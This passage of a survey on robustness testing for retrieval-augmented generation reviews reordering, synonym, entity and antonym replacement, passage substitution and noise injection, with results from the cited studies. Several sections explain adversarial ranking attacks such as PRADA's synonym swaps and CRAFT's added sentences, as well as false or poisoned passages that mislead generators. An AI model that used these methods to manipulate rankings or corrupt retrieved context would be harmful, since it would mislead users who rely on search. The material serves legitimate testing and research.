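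Adding passages usually raised average accuracy but again caused losses on individual questions. Mistral Large answered about 14% of questions correctly without passages but not with them. Showing each model its own earlier answer, written without passages, made results more consistent but limited the improvement from RAG. In systems that retrieve images as well as text, *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found that longer lists widened the gap between the middle and the ends.

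### Testing all 120 orders

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the gold passage in a fixed position among five passages, reordered the other four, and counted how often reordering produced a wrong answer on 1,000 questions. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 50.8% with the gold passage first and about 85% with it fourth or fifth.

These rates don't show that reordering broke half of the correct answers, because the paper gives no error rate for the same questions in their original order. It also doesn't make clear whether a question counts toward the rate if only one order produces a wrong answer. On the full test set, the model answered 45.8% of questions correctly in the retrieved order, although that figure includes questions for which the retriever missed the evidence. The rise from 50.8% to 85% is better evidence because it compares positions on the same measure.

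In the same paper, a single random shuffle lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 5.7 points, depending on the dataset and on which of seven modified systems the researchers tested. One shuffle gives the average effect, which is needed to choose a default order for a product. Searching through many orders is a way to find failures, and is needed when every user must get the same answer to the same question.

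Generating an answer for each of the 120 orders takes a lot of compute, but testers with access to the model's internals can generate fewer. Stable-RAG records the model's internal state for each order just before the model begins to answer, groups similar states, and generates one answer per group. These answers matched those of the other orders in their groups with an F1 of 84% for Llama 3 8B and 88% for Qwen3 8B. The model still has to read all 120 prompts, and the method may miss rare answers if it groups them with more common ones.

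### Rankers that compare candidates

A ranker that scores one passage at a time should return the same scores when the tester shuffles the candidates. Any difference suggests a software fault or random variation in the model. Language models can also rank by comparing two passages or reading a whole list, in which case the input order can affect the result. The tester has to shuffle the candidates before the ranker reads them, not after it has ranked them.

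Pairwise comparisons can be tested by presenting each pair in both orders. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this in two political science studies, and the model's choice changed in 8.8% and 8.5% of cases. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4%, so chance explains a small part of the changes. In the first study the model chose the second item more often, while in the other it chose the two positions about equally often. The final scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.98, because each item took part in many comparisons. The items were not search results, so the rates may differ for passages.

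For a ranker that reads a whole list, the tester can shuffle the candidates several times and compute Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings. Repeated runs on the same input order provide the baseline. If the ranker processes the list in batches, shuffling the whole list also changes which passages it compares directly. The tester can separate the two effects by first shuffling only within batches.

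### Order inside a passage

Sentence order can affect retrieval as well as generation. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained versions of one dense retriever on data with the answers near the beginning, middle or end of passages, or spread evenly. It then measured the accuracy of a RAG system on 11,987 questions, changing only the retriever. Accuracy was highest when the answer was in the same part of the passage as in the retriever's training data. When the system used one passage, an index of this sensitivity was 0.448 for the worst version and 0.104 for the version trained on evenly spread answers. A tester can check for this weakness by moving the sentence with the answer to another part of the passage before indexing, as long as words such as "it" still refer to the right thing.

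Shuffling words is a harsher edit, and there is little evidence on how it affects RAG answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by O'Connor and Andreas, which found that many edits that destroy information only slightly affected a transformer's predictions. A model may therefore still answer 1791 after a tester scrambles the words in passage A, since the title, "premiered" and the year are all still there.

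A better test uses a fact that depends on word order. "Salieri outlived Mozart" and "Mozart outlived Salieri" contain the same words, but only the first is true. If the model can't answer "Who died first?" without the passage, it should decline to answer once the words are shuffled. BM25 can be used to check the edit because it ignores word order. If a passage's score changes after the shuffle, the edit has also altered the words, perhaps by joining two of them or splitting a number.

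## Replacing words, entities and passages

Unlike deletion and reordering, replacement adds new text, and the expected result depends on how the new text relates to the old. A synonym should leave the output unchanged, while an antonym or a different date may require a different output. Much of the work in a replacement test is therefore checking that a synonym has the same meaning as the original word, or that a new date fits the rest of the passage.

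### Where synonyms come from

A tester can take synonyms from a thesaurus, from word vectors or from a language model.

A thesaurus groups words by sense, so the program has to pick the right sense. In passage C, "He sang Papageno" means that Schikaneder performed the role, but "sang" can also mean "informed", as when a suspect talks to the police. Replacing it with "informed" gives "He informed Papageno", which is grammatical but false. If the passage then drops in the ranking, the drop may be correct. The program also has to leave names unchanged. A flute can be a champagne glass, so a program that replaces words in titles could change Mozart's *The Magic Flute* to *The Magic Glass*.

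Word vectors are embeddings of single words, learned from the contexts in which each word appears. Opposites and names of similar things often appear in the same contexts, so the vector for "opened" may be close to the one for "closed", and the vector for "Vienna" close to the one for "Prague". PRADA, the synonym attack by Wu and colleagues, uses counter-fitted vectors, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Counter-fitting still leaves each word with only one vector, so it doesn't distinguish between the senses of a word such as "sang".

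A language model uses the whole sentence as context, so it usually picks the right sense of the word it is replacing. But a replacement can read fluently and still change the meaning, as when "It premiered in Vienna" becomes "It closed in Vienna". The model may also change words it wasn't asked to change, which a word-by-word comparison of the two texts will show.

Replacing a word in a document with a good synonym should leave the ranking stable, because the document still answers the query as well as before. Sparse retrievers are an exception. If the query contains "premiere" and the tester changes that word in a document to "debut", BM25 loses a match and the document's score falls. This drop is predictable from the BM25 formula, so testers should report replacements of query words separately from replacements of other words.

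### How far one word can move a document

Raval and Verma looked for the replacement that lowers a relevant document's score the most. Their basic objective is

$$\min_{\mathbf{n}}\ f(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{n})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\mathbf{n}\rVert_0\le c$$

where $f$ is the ranker's score for query $\mathbf{q}$ and document $\mathbf{d}$, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the change to the document's word vectors. The term $\lVert\mathbf{n}\rVert_0$ counts the changed words, so the search may change at most $c$ of them. This objective limits how many words change but not how much each one changes. A second version adds a penalty for the distance between each new word and the old one. A third penalises only changes to words that also appear in the query.

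They used two measures. Success at $k$ is the share of attacked relevant documents that fall by at least $k$ places:

$$S@k=\frac{\#\{d:\ \text{rank}(d')-\text{rank}(d)\ge k\}}{\#\{d\}}$$

where $d'$ is the edited document. The other measure counts how many non-relevant documents overtake the edited one. This count is more informative, because a relevant document that falls behind other relevant documents does the user little harm.

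The test used 220 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real questions to the Bing search engine. Each query had 5 relevant and 45 non-relevant passages, and the search edited only relevant passages in the top five. With one word changed, the results were:

| Ranker | Random word: fell at least 1 place | Random word: fell at least 5 | Searched word: fell at least 1 | Searched word: fell at least 5 | Non-relevant passages that overtook it: basic search | The same, with a penalty for distant words |
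|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 67% | 0% | 100% | 11% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Duet | 50% | 0% | 100% | 87% | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| KNRM | 58% | 1% | 100% | 89% | 11.5 | 6.2 |

For KNRM, one chosen word pushed a relevant passage below an average of 11.5 out of a possible 45 non-relevant ones. With five words, the average rose to 21.4. The search rarely needed to remove a query word from KNRM's passages, and when it was penalized for doing so, the average was still 11.1.

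The last column is the most useful for testing synonyms. When the search had to stay close to the original word, the effect almost disappeared for DRMM and Duet. KNRM still had a serious weakness, but much of the damage in the basic search came from words that were not synonyms. In one example, the search put "allowing" into a sentence about how many times the US Constitution has been amended, although no word in the original sentence has that meaning, and the passage fell four places.

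Raval and Verma report a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the original and edited texts. This doesn't show that the edits preserved the meaning, since a sentence and its negation can score just as high.

The random baseline picks a random word and replaces it with the nearest word in the vector space, so only the position is random. It also gets one attempt, while the search keeps 500 candidate edits and improves them over 100 rounds. If 1% of all possible swaps would lower a passage by five places, a single random swap would succeed 1% of the time, but 500 random swaps would include at least one success 99% of the time. The 1% and 89% in the KNRM row could therefore both accurately describe the same ranker. To measure how much the search method itself contributes, a tester would have to compare it with the best of an equal number of random swaps.

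### PRADA and the synonym task

Wu and colleagues reversed the direction. In their word substitution ranking attack, the attacker tries to raise a document by replacing important words with synonyms:

$$\text{rank}(q,d')<\text{rank}(q,d)\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{Sim}(d,d')\ge\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity to the original that the attack allows. The attacker can see the ranks but not the scores or the ranker's internals. PRADA trains a substitute model to imitate the ranker, uses it to find the words that matter most, and keeps a synonym only if the document's real rank improves.

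Wu and colleagues defined three measures for the task:

- **Success rate:** the share of documents that rank higher after the attack, even by one place.
- **Perturbation percentage:** the share of words changed.
- **Semantic similarity:** the similarity of sentence embeddings before and after the attack.

They attacked a ranker based on BERT, an early transformer model, on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections. They chose nine documents ranked between 11 and 100 for each query.

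| Method | Documents: success | Words changed | Similarity | Passages: success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 95.2% | 91.4% | 7.8% | 93.2% |
| Random words at the start | 65.9% | 13.0% | 90.9% | 9.3% | 24.5% | 78.1% |
| Random words at the end | 10.7% | 13.0% | 91.1% | 20.7% | 24.5% | 78.7% |
| Nearest words at the start | 41.9% | 13.0% | 94.3% | 14.8% | 24.5% | 85.9% |
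| Query words in place of other words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 87.9% | 99.5% | 24.0% | 85.6% |

PRADA changed far fewer words than the other methods and usually succeeded. But the second row shows that success was easy to achieve. Filling the start of a document with random words raised its rank in 66% of cases, so a success rate that high does not by itself show that an attack is clever. This random baseline, which fixes the position and draws the new word at random, differs from the one in Raval and Verma's paper, so the two are not comparable.

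Wu and colleagues then tested PRADA with parts removed. Replacing randomly chosen words instead of important ones still raised the rank of 86.1% of the documents. When they removed the last step, which restricts replacements to synonyms and tests each one against the real ranker, the success rate fell to 39.6%. This suggests that much of PRADA's success comes from trying many synonyms and keeping the ones that help.

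Three annotators also compared 360 edited documents with the originals. They scored meaning from 0 to 2, where 2 meant fully consistent and 1 meant partly relevant but still understandable, and the average was 1.37. The edits were hard to spot, as the annotators judged 85% of the edited documents to be untouched, compared with 88% of the originals. But the edits often changed the meaning despite an embedding similarity above 95%, so some of the rises in rank may not be faults in the ranker.

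### Synonym attacks on newer systems

In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) reran PRADA on rankers newer than DRMM, Duet, KNRM and the 2022 BERT ranker. They used MS MARCO passages that their main ranker, a small transformer called MiniLM, had ranked 51st to 100th.

| Ranker | Passages that rose | Passages that reached the top ten | Average places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
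| MiniLM | 59.8% | 1.2% | 13.4 |
| ELECTRA | 42.3% | 2.0% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 55.7% | 1.8% | 14.1 |
| RankZephyr | 25.4% | 0.3% | −1.6 |

RankZephyr is a language model with 7 billion parameters that ranks a list of candidates. On average, PRADA's synonym edits slightly lowered a passage's position in RankZephyr's ranking. The comparison tested whether edits that work on one ranker also work on another, so RankZephyr might still be vulnerable to synonyms chosen by a search aimed directly at it.

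Attacks that add sentences work much better than attacks that substitute synonyms on the same rankers. CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues' method, brought 44.5% of the passages into MiniLM's top ten and 19.0% into RankZephyr's. A ranker that passes a synonym test may still be easy to manipulate in other ways.

The top-ten column matters most for RAG. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that earlier work often measured attacks on candidate lists of up to 1,000 documents, whereas a RAG system typically retrieves only 5 to 10. Moving a document from rank 900 to rank 300 counts as a large success in such a study, but the document still doesn't reach the prompt.

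The objection is right, but Wei and colleagues apply it only to long documents, for which they report how often an attack moves a document into the top ten of a dense retriever. An adapted version of PRADA did so for 28.4% of documents that started between ranks 101 and 200, and for 11.2% of those that started below rank 1,000. For passages, which are closer to what most RAG systems index, they report only the top 100 and the top 1,000.

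Their PRADA figures for long documents are much higher than the 1–2% that Bigdeli and colleagues found for passages on most rankers. The two tests differ in the retriever, the length of the texts and how the attack was adapted, so the gap has no single explanation, though longer texts offer more words to replace. Adding query words to the documents beat PRADA on long documents too, and brought 37.8% of the documents from ranks 101–200 into the top ten.

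Wei and colleagues also show that the success of their own attack, which combines added text with synonyms, depends on how strictly a synonym is defined. When they raised the minimum similarity for a synonym from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of passages reaching the top 1,000 fell from 64.7% to 38.4%. Tests described as replacing words with synonyms can therefore differ greatly from one paper to another.

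A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful replacement exists, since a better search might find one. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking of words, aiming to certify mathematically that the ranking will withstand an attacker who changes up to $R$ of a document's $T$ words.

### Four ways to replace an entity

An entity is a specific person, place, date or other named thing. In question answering, the answer is often an entity, so replacing it shows where the answer came from. But the choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Suppose the tester changes every mention of 1791 in passages A and C, and the prompt tells the generator to use only the passages:

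| Replacement | Example | What it tests | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "on 30 September violin" | Whether the answer depends on this word | Decline to answer |
| Mask symbol | "on 30 September ___" | The same, without adding a misleading word | Decline to answer |
| Entity of the same type | "on 30 September 1811" | Whether the model follows the passages or its memory | 1811 |
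| Invented entities throughout | "*The Silver Reed* is an opera by Anton Velmar. It premiered in 1811." | Whether the model reads unfamiliar material as well as familiar material | 1811, when the question names the new opera |

Replacing the evidence with a random word or a mask removes it, much as deletion does, but leaves the rest of the sentence in place. With a mask, the model can also see that something is missing, which may make it more likely to decline to answer. TempPerturb-Eval uses masks for its entity test. A wrong answer is harder to interpret with a random word, because the model may be correcting what looks like a typing error.

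A replacement entity of the same type gives the model a definite alternative, so an answer of 1791 suggests that the model relied on memory, provided that no remaining passage gives the original date. The replacement must also fit the rest of the prompt. A date of 2011 would put the premiere after Bergman's 1975 film, so a model could reasonably discount the passage.

### When some passages have the wrong entity

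Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, changed the answer in only some of the retrieved passages. They used real Google queries and the top five passages for each, and replaced the correct answer with a random entity of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. They tested FiD, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions from passages, and GPT-3.5. The scores are exact match, in percent:

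| Model | No passages | 0% altered | 15% altered | 25% altered | 35% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 14.7 | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |

GPT-3.5 did worse with 35% of the retrieved passages altered than with no passages at all. This is less surprising than it looks, because the 35% is a share of all retrieved passages, and only those that contain the answer can have it replaced. In a sample that Hong and colleagues checked by hand, 146 of 320 passages contained the answer. If that sample is typical, altering 35% of all passages means altering about three quarters of those with the answer. For many questions, more passages would then have given the false answer than the correct one.

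Exact match also gives zero to both a model that reports a conflict between the sources and a model that repeats the false name, so a tester should count these two responses separately.

Hong and colleagues describe two weaknesses of swapping entities. In 27.5% of the cases they examined, the new entity didn't fit its surroundings. One altered passage says that Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret, but still mentions "his wife Gaye Raymond". A random replacement can also be the same person under another name, as when Mark Twain replaces Samuel Clemens. The passage then remains true, and a correct answer would count as evidence of memory.

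They therefore had GPT-4 rewrite the passages to fit the false answer. On a development set of 256 questions with 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 22.7 with simple swaps and 16.0 with the rewritten passages. FiD scored about 28 with both. Simple swaps can thus make a model look more robust than it is, because the model may detect that the passage is incoherent.

Giving GPT-3.5 the predictions of a small classifier trained to detect altered passages raised its score at 35% from 24.2 to 28.6, still below the 36.8 it reached from memory. Asking GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages itself helped less, raising the score to 26.8.

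### Document or memory in recent models

Published rates for how often models follow a false document vary widely. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts two results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped entities and found that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

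Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to passage quality, since a swapped entity often clashes with the surrounding text. The GPT-3.5 results from Hong and colleagues support this. But the two studies used models of different generations, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments don't separate the effect of passage quality from that of model generation.

Jeripity Venkata took 450 factual questions and put one false sentence before each, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter". When the false sentence and the question opened the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model had already given its own answer before seeing the false sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In this second condition, models also adopted false answers less often for well-known facts than for obscure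 ones.

The instruction in the prompt had an even larger effect. When the models were instructed to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in only 6–71% of cases, depending on the model. A rate of "following the document" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the prompt. Testers of a chat system should also run the replacement twice, once in a new conversation and once after the system has already answered the question.

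Results are harder to compare when studies use different measures. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites a finding that models override their memory with retrieved text about 60% of the time, but warns that this rate is not comparable with a change in F1. The rate counts how many answers follow the text, while F1 also falls when the model gives a third answer. Training also complicates comparisons between models. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses entity swaps to create training data for RAG models, and a model may do well on an entity test because it was trained on the same edit.

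### Replacing every entity with an invented one

When invented entities replace the real ones in a passage, the model has no memorised answer that could compete with the text. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model reads unfamiliar material less well.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) built the most careful version of this test so far. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten invented versions of every article, changing each person, place, date and number but keeping the structure. Each question about a real article has a counterpart for the invented versions. Earlier work used different questions for real and invented texts, which could have caused some of the difference in results.

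Most of the effort went into keeping the invented articles coherent. The rules are worth copying:

- **Totals:** if a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must add up too.
- **Order:** events stay in the same sequence after their dates change.
- **Range:** new numbers stay near the old ones, so that nobody lives to 800.
- **Linked names:** when a country's name changes, so does the word for its people.
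- **Non-existence:** a web search and a Wikipedia search confirm that the new names are not real.

An AI agent drafted the articles' annotations and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed correction, and the work took about 200 hours. Automatically generated replacements are likely to include many faulty items if nobody checks them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real articles and 92.3% with the invented ones, a 1.78-fold increase in errors. The other eight models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

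When a model got such a reasoning question wrong, its answer matched the one from the real article in only 1.0–3.2% of cases, so few of the errors were simply answers recalled from memory. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a text in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify. A wrong answer after an entity swap is therefore not by itself evidence of memory, and the test should record whether it matches the original answer.

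Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of invented entities rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. A partly changed article makes false statements about real people, so the model faces conflicts with what it learned in training as well as unfamiliar names. Testers should therefore replace every entity if they want to measure only reading, or keep the famous names and change the facts about them if they want to create a conflict.

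### Antonyms

Replacing a word with its antonym should change the answer if the question depends on that word. If a passage says "Salieri outlived Mozart" and the tester changes it to "Salieri predeceased Mozart", the answer to "Who died first?" should change from Mozart to Salieri. The tester should also ask a question that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as where the two men worked, and check that the answer stays the same.

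Replacing a word with its antonym suits yes-or-no questions and comparisons. It can't directly change an answer such as 1791, because a date has no opposite. The right antonym also depends on the word's sense. The opposite of "light" is "heavy" for a suitcase but "dark" for a room. Some pairs leave a middle ground. A soup that isn't hot may be lukewarm, so "cold" is a stronger claim than "not hot".

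When only two answers are possible, a system that guesses would change its answer half the time. It is better to score the original and edited versions together and require the right answer to both, as NevIR does with its paired queries. If a passage names real people, such as Mozart, a model may answer from its training data instead of the passage. Invented names avoid this problem, since only the passage can show whether Velmar outlived Brandt.

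There is little direct evidence on how RAG systems handle antonyms. RAG-Ex includes antonym replacement, but its published evaluation doesn't report the effect of that edit separately. Hong and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to negate sentences when it rewrote passages, but they report one score for all the rewrites. The closest evidence comes from the negation tests for retrievers and rankers, in which most dense retrievers did worse than chance. A ranker that scores only topical relevance could reasonably keep a passage at the same rank after an antonym replacement, so the clearest failures will be in the generator's answer.

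### Replacing a passage to raise a document

Goren and colleagues replaced whole passages instead of words. They wanted to help honest publishers improve a document's rank without spoiling its text. Their documents had at most 150 words, so in practice each passage was one sentence.

The program considers pairs made up of one passage to remove and one to insert, and scores each pair on two objectives. The first, $r$, is the number of places the document gains, from 0 to 4. The second, $c$, is coherence, also from 0 to 4. To measure it, crowdworkers tried to tell the edited document from the original and to point out the inserted passage. The more of them failed, the higher the score. The training label combines the two in a harmonic mean, which with equal weights is

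$$l=\frac{2rc}{r+c}$$

A replacement that gains four places and has a coherence score of 1 gets a label of 1.6, while one that gains two places and has a coherence score of 3 gets a label of 2.4. The label is zero if either score is zero.

Goren and colleagues then entered the program in ranking competitions against students, who could earn bonus marks for high ranks. The competitions covered 15 queries, with five documents competing for each. Each competitor saw the first ranking, then edited and resubmitted their document. The ranker combined 25 text features and didn't use a neural network.

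| Document | Average rank, round 1 | Average rank, round 2 | High quality, round 2 | Relevant, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by the program | 3.13 | 2.67 | 93% | 87% |
| The same document, unedited | 3.13 | 3.40 | 100% | 87% |
| Edited by students | 3.20 | 3.40 | 90% | 87% |

The second row is a control that many ranking tests lack. The unedited document fell by about a quarter of a place because its competitors had improved. The effect of the edit is therefore the difference between 3.40 and 2.67, which is larger than the rise from 3.13 to 2.67. The experiment used only 15 queries, and Goren and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant.

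In a larger comparison, the program edited 113 documents from an earlier competition. Its versions ranked higher than the students' revisions of the same documents, with an average rank of 2.67 against 3.33. But the share of relevant documents also rose, from 82% for the unedited versions to 99% for the program's. Much of the gain in rank may therefore reflect greater relevance, so it is weak evidence of a fault in the ranker.

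Quality fell with each further round of edits to the same document, partly because the program could insert the same sentence twice. Testers who make several replacements in a row should check the text after each one.

In a RAG test, replacing passages can remove evidence without shortening the prompt. Suppose a question asks for a date connected with an opera, gold passages A and C give the date, and passages B and D are irrelevant. The tester replaces A and C with passages about the same opera that don't give the date. In a control, the tester instead replaces B and D with two other irrelevant passages. If the answer changes as often in the control as in the main test, the loss of the evidence doesn't explain the change.

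## Injecting words, irrelevant passages and false statements

Injection adds text and usually leaves the original evidence in place, so a wrong answer can't come from missing evidence. Researchers call the added text "noise", but they use that word for several tests with different expected results. The table gives an example of each test, using the question of when *The Magic Flute* premiered. Passages A and C, which both give 1791, stay in the prompt. The test in the last row adds no content, but researchers often count it as noise too.

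| Kind of noise | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random words inside a passage | "It premiered lamp in Vienna carpet on 30 September 1791." | 1791 |
| Unrelated passage | "Basalt forms when lava cools quickly at the surface." | 1791 |
| Passage on the topic that lacks the answer | "The Queen of the Night's second aria reaches a high F." | 1791 |
| False passage | "*The Magic Flute* premiered in Vienna in 1811." | Report that the sources disagree |
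| Change of format | Passage A as JSON, with a title field and a text field | 1791 |

Papers do not name these tests consistently. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) uses "distracting" for a document that is on topic but lacks the answer, such as a passage about the colour of Napoleon's wife's horse when the question is about the colour of Napoleon's own horse. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a gold passage in which a false fact replaces the key fact. The expected results differ, so the two papers' figures for distracting noise are not comparable.

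On-topic passages need to be checked for the correct answer before they are used as distractors. In the running example, a passage about Mozart's *La clemenza di Tito* contains the string "1791" because that opera premiered in Prague in the same month as *The Magic Flute*, so a model could take the correct answer from the distractor.

### When random passages raised accuracy

In a well-known experiment on noise, Cuconasu and colleagues gave models a gold passage, which contained the answer, along with other passages. The questions were 2,889 real Google queries, and an output counted as correct if it contained the answer. Adding passages that the retriever ranked highly but that lacked the answer lowered accuracy, as expected. But adding passages drawn at random from 21 million Wikipedia passages could raise accuracy when the gold passage was next to the question.

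Cuconasu and colleagues then added random passages to the results of a real retriever. Accuracy rose by up to 7 percentage points, from about 20% to about 27%. People often report this as a 35% gain without saying that the figure is relative. Text from Reddit and strings of nonsense words also helped, so the gain can't have come from the content of the passages. They suggested that extra text stops the model's attention from collapsing onto too few tokens.

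The models performed poorly even without noise. Given only the gold passage, one model was asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. According to the passage, Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian, but the model answered "Han Solo".

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment with two of the original models and got the same effect. They then changed the settings:

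| Setting | Original experiment | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 and MPT, among others | Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 |
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | Full |
| Prompt format | Raw text | The chat format each model expects |
| Instruction | Answer in at most five tokens, or reply "NO-RES" | No five-token limit, and softer wording in one version |
| Longest possible output | 15 tokens | 100 tokens |

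With the looser prompts and the longer limit, accuracy without noise improved and the benefit of random passages shrank, disappearing for several of the newer models and becoming much weaker for Llama 3. Mazuryk and colleagues also found that many errors came from answers that were cut off by the limit or malformed.

A 15-token limit can easily produce a false effect of this kind. A model that begins its answer with "Based on the documents provided, the opera *The Magic Flute* by Mozart premiered in" may run out of tokens before it reaches the year. If random passages make the model answer more briefly, accuracy rises even though the model is no better at finding the evidence. This probably explains part of the original result, though not necessarily all of it.

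The effect therefore occurs in some older models under tight output limits, but it isn't a good reason to add random passages to a working system. The newer models in this comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't rule out the effect in other models. A tester who sees noise improve a score should first read the outputs and count how many the output limit cut short.

### Varying the amount of noise at a fixed length

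On-topic passages that lack the answer, called distractors, usually lower performance. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025, accepted at SIGIR 2026), Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki tested this on about 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two, three or four passages. They gave the model every passage it needed, plus one or two distractors. A single distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on two-passage questions, 13.5% on three-passage questions and 14.4% on four-passage questions.

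They describe the harder questions as more resilient, but the distractor was a smaller share of those prompts. When a question needs two passages, adding one distractor makes the prompt about 50% longer, and the distractor is a third of the passages. When a question needs four, the prompt grows by about 25%, and the distractor is only a fifth of the passages. The generator, Flan-T5-XL, is a small model from 2022, so little can be inferred about current systems from the size of the drop.

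Iratni and colleagues also simulated a perfect retriever. Exact match was 56.4% when each question came with only the passages it needed, and 48.1% when every question came with five passages. With a real dense retriever, keeping only as many passages as the question needed scored lower (12.8%) than keeping the top five (14.1%), because the shorter list often left out a needed passage.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of noise from the effect of length. Three designs are possible:

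| Design | Length of the prompt | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the gold passages | Grows | Constant |
| Replace gold passages with noise | Constant | Falls |
| Replace harmless filler with noise | Constant | Constant |

Only the last design changes the noise alone. For the running example, the tester could carry it out like this:

1. Fix the prompt at ten passages. Put A last, next to the question, and leave out C because it also gives the date.
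2. Fill the other nine places with unrelated passages of about the same number of tokens. This is the reference run.
3. Replace one filler passage with a passage of the noise under test, then three, then all nine. Keep the earlier replacements at each step, so that a higher dose contains the lower one.
4. Repeat with other randomly chosen noise passages, because one draw may be unusually misleading.

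Unrelated passages are also noise, so the test measures how much worse the chosen noise is than unrelated text. A run with A alone shows the effect of this filler. If the chosen noise is unrelated passages, the design can't separate the effect of their amount from the effect of input length, so a tester can only report accuracy at several lengths.

*Magic Mushroom* keeps the length roughly constant by always using ten passages, but it replaces gold passages with noise. Zhang and colleagues built it from 7,468 questions that need one passage and 3,925 that need several. Each question comes with ten gold passages, most of them GPT-4 paraphrases, and four kinds of noise:

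- **Distracting:** the gold passage with its key facts replaced by false ones.
- **Low-quality:** related passages with false facts, little information or broken formatting.
- **Inconsequential:** nearby paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page, which GPT-4 checked for accuracy and for the absence of the answer.
- **Irrelevant:** passages from the Wikipedia page for a different question.

The low-quality group is awkward because it mixes false statements with bad formatting. The main experiment drew on all four kinds. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the scores below are percentages of the maximum for questions that need one passage:

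| Model | No noise | 50% noise | 90% noise | All noise | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.9 | 75.0 | 58.8 | 28.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84.3 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 41.2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a collapse in performance once more than half of the passages are noise. At least part of this collapse comes from lost evidence, because each noise passage replaces one of ten copies of the same evidence in the prompt. Going from nine noise passages to ten removes the last copy, and that step alone lowers scores by 27 to 38 points. All three models then score lower than they do with no passages, so the noise itself also does harm.

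The share of noise is also a poor measure of how strong a perturbation is, because some kinds of noise do much more damage than others. Two mixtures in *Magic Mushroom* each contained 30% gold passages, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.8 on one and 75.2 on the other. When Zhang and colleagues tested each kind separately, false passages did the most damage and unrelated passages the least. Without false passages, performance held up until about 90% of the prompt was noise.

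One of their examples overstates the effect of noise. They report that only 10% distracting noise brought Llama 3.1 8B down to 40.56% when it used SKR, a method meant to stop the model relying on unhelpful documents. But that combination scored 41.5% without noise, so the noise lowered the score by about one point. Most of the loss came from SKR, which discouraged the model from using good passages.

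### False statements in the knowledge base

*RAGStress*, from October 2026, damages the stored documents themselves, which is closer to an error in a company's files. It turns each multiple-choice question into a short reference document and has a language model write the damaged versions. The retriever returns five documents, and a filter lets it see only one type and severity of damage at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three severities where they apply:

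| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
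| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The clean scores are so high because each clean document states which option is correct, so any model that can copy a letter gets nearly full marks. The five models look equally good until the documents are false, and their scores without documents don't predict how well they handle false ones. Qwen3-32B beats Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without documents but trails it by about 45 points under factual corruption.

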